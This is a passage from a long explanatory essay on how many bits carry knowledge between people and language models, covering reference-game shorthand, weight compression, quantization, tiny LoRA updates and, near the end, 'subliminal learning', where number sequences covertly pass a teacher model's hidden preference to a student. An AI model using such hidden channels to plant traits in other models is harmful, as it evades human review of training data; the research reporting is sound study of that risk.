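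However, the bound doesn't explain why the first descriptions were so long. For twelve equally likely figures and a thousandfold difference in expectations, it is about 26 bits, but directors used about 410. One reason is that ordinary English is not an optimal code, but the bigger reason is probably that the theory assumes a dictionary already exists. No English dictionary links "ice skater" to that particular tangram, so the pair had to create the link themselves.

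### What the shared prior costs

The pair could create it in one sentence because both already spoke English. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much a person has to learn to speak English. For each kind of knowledge, they subtracted the learner's uncertainty after learning from the uncertainty before.

| Knowledge of English | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
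|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sounds of each word | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 554,000 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 0.8 million | 12.5 million | 40.8 million |

The best guess equals about six copies of the cooks' recipe book, or 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. Word meanings account for 96% of it. To estimate them, Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions. Using distances between words in a lexical database, they judged that learning a word takes about one bit per dimension, or 300 bits per word, and multiplied that by 40,000 words and idioms. The high estimate uses 500 dimensions and two bits per dimension. The low estimate assumes that children already have all 40,000 concepts and only need to work out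 which word goes with which concept.

The 1.5 megabytes are largely the product of three rough numbers, and the authors present the total as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It leaves out intonation, individual accents and knowledge of which words tend to follow one another. It also omits most knowledge of the world, though "the ice skater" would be little help to someone who had never seen or heard of skating.

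"The ice skater" takes only 30 bits because the listener has already spent years learning English. Adding the 12.5 million bits it took to learn English would make the message about 400,000 times as long. That would be right if the listener had learned English for this one message, but people use the same English for everything else they hear. Xie and Alanwar compare it to a technical standard, which each member learns once and which lets each later message take very few bits.

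They estimate that a person takes in 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20. If the person takes in as many again over the next 20 years, the 12.5 million bits work out to roughly 0.03 to 0.4 bits per word, compared with about ten bits for the word itself.

This calculation favours the reply because it counts only what the learner retained. The words heard while learning carried 300 million to 4 billion bits. Spreading all of those over the next 20 years of use would double the bits counted for every word, and spreading them over 60 years would add a third. This overcounts, because most of what children hear also tells them something at the time, such as that dinner is ready. Even so, the number of bits added per message is modest for anyone who keeps using the language.

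A pair's private labels take even less effort to establish. The director has to describe the figure at length in the first round anyway, so the label takes no extra work. Over six rounds with the first matcher, directors used about 101 words per figure, compared with 244 if they had repeated a description of the original length each time. The objection is stronger when partners keep changing, because each new partner needs a long description again.

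### Do language models form such shorthand?

Two copies of the same language model start with the same expectations, so in the theory α is 1 and short messages should be safe from the beginning. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested 45 pairs of agents running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on a tangram game that 42 human pairs had already played. One partner describes a highlighted piece on a board of 20, the other identifies it, and they swap roles after each success. The agents named a piece by a two-letter tag instead of clicking on it, and they could see the full history of their game.

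The GPT-5 agents found the right piece in 95% of rounds, using about 129 words per round, compared with 99.8% and 21 words for people. The agents' wording also overlapped almost completely. To test whether partners had agreed on labels, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by matching one partner's words from one game with the other partner's words about the same target from a different game. Human overlap was clearly lower in these pairs, as expected if people had settled on labels with their partners. The agents' overlap showed no detectable difference, because they used the same words simply by being the same model.

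Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents kept their effort constant instead of shortening their descriptions, but the agents had fewer chances than people to shorten them. A game ended as soon as the describing agent revealed the tag, so agent pairs averaged 20 rounds, about one per piece, compared with almost four per piece for people. The average of 129 words is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 is wordy, but weaker evidence that it would stay wordy with practice.

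Hua and Artzi found in 2024 that leading models could understand a partner's increasingly short descriptions but did not shorten their own. Vaduguru and colleagues reported in 2026 that models form conventions only when their training rewards both success and short messages. This suggests that models lack the incentive to be brief more than the ability. The tangram game deducts points for wrong answers but not for long descriptions, so an agent can add a hundred words without penalty, whereas a human director has to say each one aloud.

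## Copying a whole model: how much of its file is knowledge

Both GPT-5 agents in the tangram game ran on copies of the same weights. Even a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, has a payload of 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. At Hinton's trillion bits per second, it reaches another machine in about an eighth of a second. Reading it aloud at 39 bits per second would take 104 years. But some of those bits can't be knowledge, because the file can shrink a good deal without changing what the model does.

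### Shrinking the file

Many language models store their weights in a format called bfloat16, which works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent (roughly, how large the number is) and seven give the digits. Most weights in a trained model are of similar size, so the same few exponents recur. *ZipServ* (2026), which covers Meta's Llama-3-8B and two larger models, reports that seven of the 256 possible exponents account for more than 95% of the weights. The entropy of the exponent is therefore about 2.6 bits instead of eight. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the sign and digits hardly compress. The compressed file therefore needs about 10.6 bits per weight, or 85 billion bits for the 8-billion-weight model, and a program can restore the original exactly.

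Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, found 10 to 12 bits per weight in models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. For weights first rounded to four bits, they report only 0.6 to 1 bit. This lower figure, which would reduce the 8-billion-weight model to between 5 and 8 billion bits, is misleading because crude rounding can give most weights the same value. The result then compresses well because the rounding has destroyed the differences between weights. Tan and colleagues measured size and speed, but not whether models rounded this way still worked. For AWQ, a 4-bit format designed to limit the damage from rounding, they found that the stored size is 1.1 to 1.3 times the entropy, which implies at least 3 bits per weight.

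Entropy is also nearly the same for a trained model as for noise. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculated that random numbers from a bell curve have 10.46 bits of entropy each in bfloat16. A file of 8 billion such numbers would compress to about 84 billion bits, almost exactly as far as the trained model, and a machine that loaded it would produce gibberish. (These figures treat each weight separately. Patterns that link one weight to another could allow more compression.)

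Rounding the weights to fewer bits, known as quantization, shrinks the file further but changes the model, so one has to test what it can still do. Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, ran a 4-bit Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights on 529,939 clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It answered 67% correctly overall, and 65% of the clues broadcast after its training data ended. The model can't have memorised those later clues, although many presumably ask about old facts. On a smaller sample, with more lenient marking, a 4-bit Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 67.9%.

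At four bits per weight, the weights of the 8-billion-weight model take up 32 billion bits. The actual file is somewhat larger because such formats also store scaling factors. Noever and McKee's 14-billion-weight model is a 9-gigabyte file, or about 5 bits per weight. All their small models were 4-bit versions, so the scores show that a great deal of knowledge remains after rounding, but not how much the models held before it.

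### Counting the facts in a model

To find out what rounding destroys, one needs a model whose training data contain a known number of bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, created such data by inventing up to 20 million people. Each has a name, a pronoun and five independently chosen facts, namely a birth date, birth city, university, main subject and employer. There are 200 possible cities and 263 possible employers, for example. Apart from the name, each person carries

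log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) = 47.6 bits

where 67,200 is the number of possible birth dates. A program then turned the facts into short biographies, with varied wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on them from scratch.

They counted only the words that state a fact. A model that gives the right employer a probability of 1 in 263 has learned nothing about it, and one that gives it a probability of one has stored all 8 bits. In general,

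bits stored per person = (log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − fact loss)

N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of facts. The losses are the bits the trained model still needs to identify the name and the facts. With ten million people, even a perfect model needs 23.3 bits to identify the subject of a biography, so the name contributes only about 4 bits.

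When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. The models ranged from 1 million to 500 million weights. When the text stated each fact only 100 times, storage fell to about 1 bit per weight. After fine-tuning on some questions, the models could answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", so they had not just learned to repeat the biographies in the training text.

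Rounding these models' weights to eight bits after training removed almost none of their stored knowledge. Rounding to four bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight, a loss of about two thirds. Allen-Zhu and Li's models already held as much knowledge as they could, and a model with spare capacity may lose less, which may explain why the *Jeopardy!* scores seem to conflict with this result.

In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) found some support for this in models they trained at low precision from the start. Their "ternary" models, in which most weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, had 25 million and 50 million weights. When the data held more facts than the models had room for, the ternary models stored 9% and 6% as much as equivalent 16-bit models. When the data covered fewer people, they stored 49% and 78% as much.

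Much of the loss also happened late in training, after the models had learned the facts, and a different training schedule raised the stored knowledge by factors of 2.7 and 4.3. Low precision alone therefore doesn't explain the loss. But when Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded finished models to fewer than four bits, the methods they tried left no measurable knowledge.

Ordinary tests can miss such damage. At 25 million weights, the ternary model stored one-eleventh as much knowledge as the 16-bit model, but its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 1.6 times as high. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports something similar in heavily quantized small models, which still write rare words they can no longer define. On this evidence, eight bits per weight is safe, and four is good enough for many uses, though it probably loses some rarer facts. Quantizing below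 four bits after training is risky, at least with the methods tested so far.

### Filling a model with random strings

Invented biographies test one kind of knowledge. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, wanted the most that a model can memorise of anything. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token then carries 11 bits and a string 704. No string helps to predict another, so a model can do better than guessing only if it has stored something about that particular string:

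bits memorised = 704 − (−log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the trained model gives the whole string. Morris and colleagues added up the bits for all the strings and repeated the training with increasingly large sets of strings. The total rose, then levelled off at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million weights. The average across all the models was 3.5 bits per weight, and the paper's headline figure is 3.6. Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit weights doubled the file size but raised the average only to 3.8.

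Later work supports the figure for this test. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, retrained all the weights of a small model on random strings and found that it stored 3.0 bits per weight after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Other tests give different values; in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that had to learn random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per weight.

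*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per weight as a refinement of Allen-Zhu and Li's 2. It is more accurate to treat the two figures as measurements of different things, because a fact is useful only if the model can recall it when given a name in a new sentence, whereas a random string only has to be reproduced as it appeared in training. The models also received different amounts of training. Morris and colleagues' 6.86-million-weight model would be trained about 57,000 times on a set of strings just large enough to fill it, while Allen-Zhu and Li's figure comes from stating each biographical fact 1,000 times.

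For the 8-billion-weight model, the corrections come to:

| What the count includes | Bits per weight | Whole model (billion bits) |
|---|---|---|
| File in bfloat16 | 16 | 128 |
| The same file after lossless compression | 10.6 | 85 |
| Weights rounded to eight bits | 8 | 64 |
| Weights rounded to four bits | 4 | 32 |
| Random strings the model could memorise | 3.6 | 29 |
| Biographical facts the model could store | 2 | 16 |

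The payload shrinks by a factor of 4.4 if we count random strings and 8 if we count facts. By Hinton's figures, machines share information a hundred billion times faster than people do by speaking, and dividing that by eight still leaves a factor of more than ten billion. Redundancy in the file therefore explains very little of the gap.

The last two rows are upper limits for the kind of training that produced them, though Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on capacity because a better training method might store more. Both rows are also extrapolations, because the largest models tested had 20 million weights for random strings and 500 million for biographies. Ordinary training text is much less favourable for storing knowledge. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk text with one part of biographies and stated each fact 100 times, the models stored 20 times less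 useful knowledge. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

A model filled with 29 billion bits of random strings would reach its capacity but be useless. A model that has learned to multiply can work out 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored the answer, and Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude answers worked out this way from their count. Such general rules must make up much of what a real model learns, because its training text far exceeds what it can store. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per weight it has room for about 0.002 bits per token.

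### The order of the hidden units

A network's file also contains arbitrary choices, which might seem to make up a large part of it. Inside a typical layer, one matrix of weights, W₁, leads from the input to a row of hidden units, and a second, W₂, leads from those units to the output:

output = W₂ f(W₁ × input)

where f is a simple function that acts on each unit separately. Each row of W₁ holds the weights into one unit, and each column of W₂ holds the weights out of it. Swapping two rows of W₁ and the same two columns of W₂ makes the two units change places. The output adds up the same contributions in a different order, so it stays the same.

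With 4,096 hidden units there are 4,096! orders (4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1), and all of them give the same network. A sender who doesn't care which order the receiver gets could save at most

log₂(4,096!) ≈ 49,152 − 5,909 + 7 = 43,250 bits

The three terms come from Stirling's approximation, n log₂ n − n log₂ e + ½ log₂(2πn). If the layer's input and output also have 4,096 numbers each, the two matrices together contain

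2 × 4,096² × 16 = 536,870,912 bits

The units' order accounts for only 0.008% of the payload, even though the number of possible orders is enormous. Specifying a unit's place among 4,096 takes at most 12 bits, while its 8,192 incoming and outgoing weights take 131,072 bits. Even at 2 bits per weight, the order would be less than 0.1% of the payload.

### What the copy can do

Every correction so far has lowered the machines' figure, but the channel rate also leaves out things that favour them. The first is that a copied model works as soon as it arrives, without further training. The receiving machine needs enough memory and a program that runs this type of network. That program is part of the shared prior, as English is for a listener. Noever and McKee ran 41 years of *Jeopardy!* clues through a 9-gigabyte model in 4.6 hours on a single workstation-class graphics processor.

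The file also contains skills that nobody has put into words. For IBM's Watson, which beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, engineers had to build separate components to work out what a clue was asking and to deal with puns. Qwen2.5 learned to interpret clues through training. No one wrote the rules it follows or could dictate them to a pupil, but a copy of the file has all the original's skills. It also has the same weaknesses, such as getting only 58% of the wordplay clues right.

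Copies can also spread quickly, which the channel rate doesn't capture because it describes only a single link. Each machine that has the file can pass it on, so the number of copies can double with every round of sending. Ten rounds turn one copy into 1,024, which takes just over a second if every link carries a trillion bits per second. A radio lecture also reaches thousands of people, but each listener has to learn the material separately.

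But copying may not count as sharing, because the new model replaces the old one, whereas what a person learns from a lecture normally adds to what they already knew. If a machine running the 8-billion-weight Llama model overwrites it with Noever and McKee's 7-billion-weight Qwen model, its score on their sample drops from 67.9% to 59.7%, even though it has received at least 37 billion bits.

How much this matters depends on who counts as the receiver. If a machine had no model, everything the copy can do is knowledge gained. A machine that already had a model can keep both files, if it has enough disk space, and use whichever model suits the question. Its owner gains too, but the old model learns nothing from the new one.

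Hinton's averaging combines what two models have learned only because the copies start out identical. If someone shuffles the hidden units in one of two identical networks, the two still give the same answers, but averaging their weights blends unrelated units and usually ruins the result. The order of the units takes up a negligible part of the payload, but averaging can't merge even two models with the same knowledge until their units are matched up again.

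## A 26-byte update and the base model that makes it work

Two machines that hold the same base model already have matching units, so the sender can leave out everything they share and send only the weight update, the change made by further training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) investigated how small that update can be. They raised the maths scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, by training only 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is less than the 226 bits needed to record the order of a shuffled deck of cards. The full model file has about 122 billion bits, or 586 million times as many as the update.

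### Thirteen numbers for 196 matrices

The usual way to keep an update small is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A full update to a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves the matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + AB

If A is one column wide and B is one row high, the update has rank one, and training finds only 8,192 numbers. But every matrix needs its own A and B, so LoRA at its smallest setting still trains about 3 million numbers for an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

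TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues propose, gets its directions from the base model instead of learning them. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits W into simple patterns. Each pattern links one direction in the matrix's input to one direction in its output, and the calculation ranks the patterns by strength. TinyLoRA keeps the strongest r patterns, described by the matrices U, Σ and V, and changes how they combine:

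W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Vᵀ, on the right, is applied first and measures how far the input points in each of the r directions. The sum in brackets is a small r-by-r table that mixes these measurements, and UΣ turns the result back into an output. P₁ to Pᵤ are fixed tables of random numbers. Training adjusts only v₁ to vᵤ, which set how much each random table contributes to the sum. If they are all zero, the model is unchanged. In the main experiments r is 2, so each table has four entries.

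Several matrices can also share the same v. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices in each, so giving every matrix its own number takes 196 numbers. With 13, about 15 matrices share each number. The update still changes billions of weights, but only 13 numbers can vary independently.

### How much the scores rose

Morris and colleagues trained the model on 8,523 difficult competition problems and tested it on six sets of maths questions. The table gives the percentage scores on four of the sets and the average across all six.

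| Numbers trained | Payload (bits) | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 208 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 3,136 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 122 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Full training raised the average by 14.9 points. Thirteen numbers achieved 9.8 of those points, or about two thirds, and 196 numbers achieved 87%.

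The averages are less precise than they look. AIME and AMC, two American competitions, have only 30 and 40 problems in these sets, yet together they account for almost two thirds of the gain from 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues also took the scores in the first and last rows from another group's earlier paper, so small differences in how the two groups ran the tests may have affected the comparison.

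The discrepancy is bigger for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In the table, the untrained model scores 88.2%, and training 13 numbers adds 3.6 points. The paper's text describes a separate experiment, using GSM8K's own problems for training, in which training 13 numbers raises the same model's score from 76% to 91%. The table gives 76.0% as the score of a smaller model with 3 billion weights, so the text may quote the wrong row. The two experiments may also have used different instructions or marked answers differently. If so, part of the 15-point gain could come from learning to present answers in the form the marking program expects. The ten-point gain on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, is better evidence that the small update works.

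### At most one bit per attempt

Morris and colleagues trained these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. On GSM8K, the model wrote four solutions to each of 7,500 problems. A program checked each final answer against the correct one, and the solution earned a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. Training then made the model more likely to write solutions like those that earned a 1.

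If the model makes k attempts at a problem and succeeds with probability p, the rewards tell it at most

k × H(R) bits, where H(R) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(R), the entropy of a single reward, reaches one bit when success and failure are equally likely. It falls to 0.80 bits when the model succeeds 76% of the time and to 0.29 bits when it succeeds 95% of the time. The attempts may run to thousands of words, but the model wrote them itself, so without the rewards they contain nothing about how to do better.

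Three passes through the problems come to 90,000 attempts, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the size of the update. The low rate per attempt therefore can't fully explain why 208 bits are enough. Most of the rewards must have favoured the same few changes. Morris and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes such changes easy to find because the model writes new attempts on every pass. Features that help it succeed consistently coincide with the reward, while accidental features vary and cancel out.

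Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, was much less effective than reinforcement learning with small updates. It raised the model's score from the 76% baseline to 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

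They suggest that the reason is how much the model has to learn. At one bit per character, a 500-character worked solution carries about 500 bits, and 7,500 solutions carry about 3.75 million. Some of those bits concern the arithmetic, and the rest concern style, such as whether the writer prefers "so" to "therefore" or puts a unit after every number. The training objective penalises a badly predicted "therefore" just as it penalises a badly predicted sum, and a 208-bit update doesn't have room for both.

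This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once, because the imitating model both received more bits and learned from text that someone else had written. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) partly separates the two. It trained TinyLoRA updates by on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own attempts and a stronger teacher model supplies its probabilities for every token, which is far richer feedback than right or wrong. In a comparison on maths problems with the same number of training steps, distillation earned rewards about 10% higher than reinforcement learning, whereas it should have done worse if a small update could cope only with sparse feedback. For a model, learning from its own attempts may therefore matter more than receiving few bits. However, the teacher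 had itself learned by reinforcement learning from the same base model, so it was probably easier to imitate than a human textbook.

### New knowledge or old knowledge brought out

An update of 208 bits can hold the facts about four of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, but not the algebra and geometry needed to solve ten more AMC problems out of 40. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model's weights already contain this knowledge, and that the update changes only the style of the model's answers. In particular, it may lead the model to write longer solutions, which other work has found to improve results in maths. In Morris and colleagues' training runs, the larger updates produced both longer answers and higher rewards.

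*Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Li and Wang, 2026) also supports this view, with tests of Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction training, on MATH500. The model solved about 32% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 76.6% with eight attempts at each. Reinforcement learning on all the weights raised the single-attempt score to 75.0%, so the trained model solved roughly as many problems in one attempt as the untrained model did in eight. With eight attempts, the trained model solved 88.8%, about 12 points more than the untrained model. Those points may reflect new ability, or problems that the untrained model would have solved with more attempts.

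How much the model has gained depends on the test. Eight attempts can substitute for training only if someone can tell which of them is right. For anyone who has to rely on the first answer, moving from 32% to 75% is a large gain in what the model can do.

The size of the update needed also depends on the base model. Llama models needed updates about ten times larger than Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. With 100 trained numbers each, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model scored 74% on GSM8K and a Llama model of the same size scored 60%. Morris and colleagues note that this difference fits recent suggestions that Qwen's earlier training included similar problems. They cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who argue that such contamination makes some reinforcement-learning results unreliable.

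If Qwen had memorised some of the test problems, the update would partly work by prompting it to recall answers, and the scores would overstate its skill at new problems. Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama also improves, reaching 85% on GSM8K with about 500 trained numbers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models need fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their best performance. But larger models have probably also memorised more, so this trend doesn't show whether the gains come from recall or skill.

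### What the 208 bits leave out

To use the 13 numbers, the receiver needs the base model, the TinyLoRA program and the same random tables. The tables take up almost no space, because a random-number generator with the same starting seed reproduces them exactly. U, Σ and V don't need to be sent, because the receiver can calculate them from its own weights. All of this is part of the shared prior, like the cooks' book.

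Zhu and colleagues counted all the bits in such a message for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They assumed the receiver already knew the positions of the adapted matrices, the decomposition, the random seed and a few fixed settings, so they counted these as zero bits. The message contained 3,984 trained numbers, which they rounded to five levels. They added 80 bits to specify the five levels and 4 bits to identify which of ten rounding schemes they had chosen.

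| Subject | Size of the update (bits) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,726 |
| Programming | 3,426 |
| General knowledge | 3,710 |
| Database queries | 7,987 |

The programming and general-knowledge updates are smaller because more than 80% of their numbers rounded to a level close to zero. The rounded updates retained 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the teacher models, whose updates took up almost 15,000 times as much space on average. This result is the closest so far to an independent replication of TinyLoRA, and it extends the method beyond maths. However, the updates were 16 to 38 times larger than TinyLoRA's 208-bit update, and the base model was another Qwen model.

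Zhu and colleagues wanted short updates because these allow a guarantee about new problems. With high probability, accuracy on new problems from the same source is lower than accuracy on the training problems by no more than about

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

where C is the size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. The maths update has 7,726 bits and 456,285 training problems, which gives 7.7 percentage points before some smaller corrections. An update this short can't store an answer to each of 456,285 problems, so if it helps with most of them, it must do so in a general way. But the guarantee assumes that nothing about the base model depends on those problems. Qwen3.5 may well have read public collections of maths problems before Zhu and colleagues drew their training set from one.

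The bit count also leaves out the search for the numbers. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each size of update, with three random seeds, and kept the best rate. Stating the chosen rate would add only log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, to the message, but finding it took a lot of computation. A single run on GSM8K required 90,000 attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each, and a receiver that gets the 26 bytes can skip all of them. As in Hinton's averaging, a receiver with the problems and the full training recipe could compute the same numbers itself, so the message saves only computation.

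### Compressing an ordinary update

Updates trained without a size limit are harder to shrink. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning makes small, relatively sparse changes, mainly to a subnetwork of the model. In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined updates to models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. When they reset the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, to their values before training, reasoning performance hardly changed. They also split each update into ranked patterns, as TinyLoRA does with the weights. The strongest 10% of the patterns recovered more than 95% of the trained model's reasoning performance. In one 1.5-billion-weight model, the strongest 10% raised accuracy from 23.3% to 40.3%, while the weakest 50% raised it only to around 30%.

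Keeping 10% of the patterns in a square matrix takes about 20% as many numbers as the full matrix. With 4,096 rows and columns, 10% is about 410 patterns, and each needs 4,096 numbers for its input direction and another 4,096 for its output direction. That comes to 3.4 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. If every matrix in a 7.6-billion-weight model compressed this well, the update would still take more than 20 billion bits.

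TinyLoRA's update is about a hundred million times smaller than that because the limit applied from the start of training, so reinforcement learning had to find a good solution among the few that 13 numbers can describe. Cai and colleagues instead compressed the result of unrestricted training, which can include many changes that do little for the task. In their comparison, reinforcement learning put more of its change into these low-value parts than distillation did. The size of an ordinary update is therefore a poor guide to how many bits the same improvement needs, and finding that out requires trying to train a smaller update.

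### The same update in another model

A LoRA update can also do little for a model it wasn't trained on, even if the model's matrices have the right dimensions. Tian and colleagues trained an update on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in maths, and added it without further training to Qwen2.5-7B, whose matrices have the same dimensions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 32.1% to 34.8%. A LoRA update with the same payload, trained on Qwen2.5-7B itself, raised the score from 32.1% to 65.7%.

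Tian and colleagues designed an update that transfers better. It leaves the old weights unchanged and adds small components to every layer, which the receiving model runs alongside its own. These components contain about 90 million numbers, or 1.4 billion bits at 16 bits each, and they raised the same model's score from 32.1% to 40.9%. This 8.8-point gain is slightly smaller than the 10-point gain on MATH500 that a 208-bit update gave the model it was trained for. The comparison is rough because the base models and test settings differ, but the larger update contains about seven million times as many bits.

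Tian and colleagues also tried inserting the same components more than once. In a separate run, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.5% with one copy and 53.3% with four. The extra copies required no new information from the sender except an instruction to repeat the components. On a Llama model, however, one copy helped and every further copy lowered the score, so the best number of copies depended on the receiver.

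The 13 numbers are unlikely to transfer to another model. Its U, Σ and V would come from its own weights, so the same numbers would change different directions in it.

### Number sequences that pass on a preference

The effect of a weight update depends on the base model because the update is a change to that model's weights. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that the effect of training text can also depend on the base model, even when the text appears to contain only numbers.

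The researchers first give a teacher model a hidden instruction, for example that it loves owls. The teacher then continues short sequences of numbers with up to ten more, each of at most three digits, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything else. They train a student on the remaining sequences. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal afterwards, its answer is often the owl.

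Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both student and teacher, with the teacher having a preference for cats. They asked each student 50 versions of the question, 20 times each. After training on 25,800 sequences, a student with a rank-one LoRA update named cats 87% of the time, compared with only 3% for a student whose weights could all be changed. These are best cases, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that passed on the preference most strongly.

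Each sequence of ten numbers of up to three digits carries at most 100 bits, so the 25,800 sequences carry up to 2.6 million bits. A student model with the right starting weights can learn a preference for cats from them, though the sentence "You love cats" takes only about 30 bits at ten bits per word. A person who reads all the sequences finds no sign of a cat in them.

The theorem that Cloud and colleagues offer as an explanation needs only a little calculus. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output shifts by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive each output is to each weight. The student now takes one small training step to bring its own output closer to the teacher's. With squared error and a step size η, its weights change by

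ηJᵀJΔ

The dot product of this change with the teacher's change Δ is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative. So whatever the input, the student's weights move in the teacher's direction, or at least not against it. The input can be numbers even if the teacher's change concerns owls, because the same weights affect both. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, and the dot product can have either sign.

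The theorem covers less than the experiment. It describes a single small step and a teacher whose weights have changed, but a hidden instruction leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with teachers trained to have the preference, which is closer to what the theorem describes. Even then, moving slightly towards the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait, as the 3% result shows.

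*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an account that does cover instructed teachers. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's hidden states in a nearly constant direction. Researchers can add such a shift, called a steering vector, to a model's hidden states directly. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its sequences, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Reversing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference. The shift affects both what the model writes about animals and which numbers it chooses, so a student that learns to reproduce the numbers also learns the shift and the preference.

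The receiver must also be able to express the trait. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For four of them, steering vectors never made the untrained model name the animal, and training on number sequences didn't pass on a preference for any of those four. Stronger signals can transmit more. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher a steering vector instead of an instruction, and their students became more likely to produce particular multi-word phrases.

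Researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues concluded in 2026 that it was an artefact of LoRA, and Blank and colleagues argued that it needs an adaptive optimizer, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight. Feng and colleagues found that neither is necessary if there is enough data. With 500,000 different sequences, students that could change all their weights also acquired a strong preference. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times had a much weaker effect on students with larger LoRA updates. A student can memorise a small set of sequences, but with a larger set it is easier to learn what the sequences have in common, which here includes the teacher's shift.

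If the student starts from a different model, the preference generally doesn't transfer. To test why, Blank and colleagues gave OLMo, a model from another developer, its own steering vector for a trait and measured how well it predicted the numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait. The vector made OLMo's predictions worse. The link between a preference for an animal and the choice of certain numbers therefore seems to be arbitrary and specific to each model's weights.

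The rule has exceptions. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer with number sequences between different base models. In a related experiment by Draganov and colleagues, the teacher answered ordinary questions in words instead of continuing sequences, and its preference passed to other models. Later investigators found that filtering had left faint traces of the preference in the answers, and that people and other models could often identify the preference by reading them. Those traces were in ordinary language, which every model in the experiment had already learned.

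## Sending internal states instead of text

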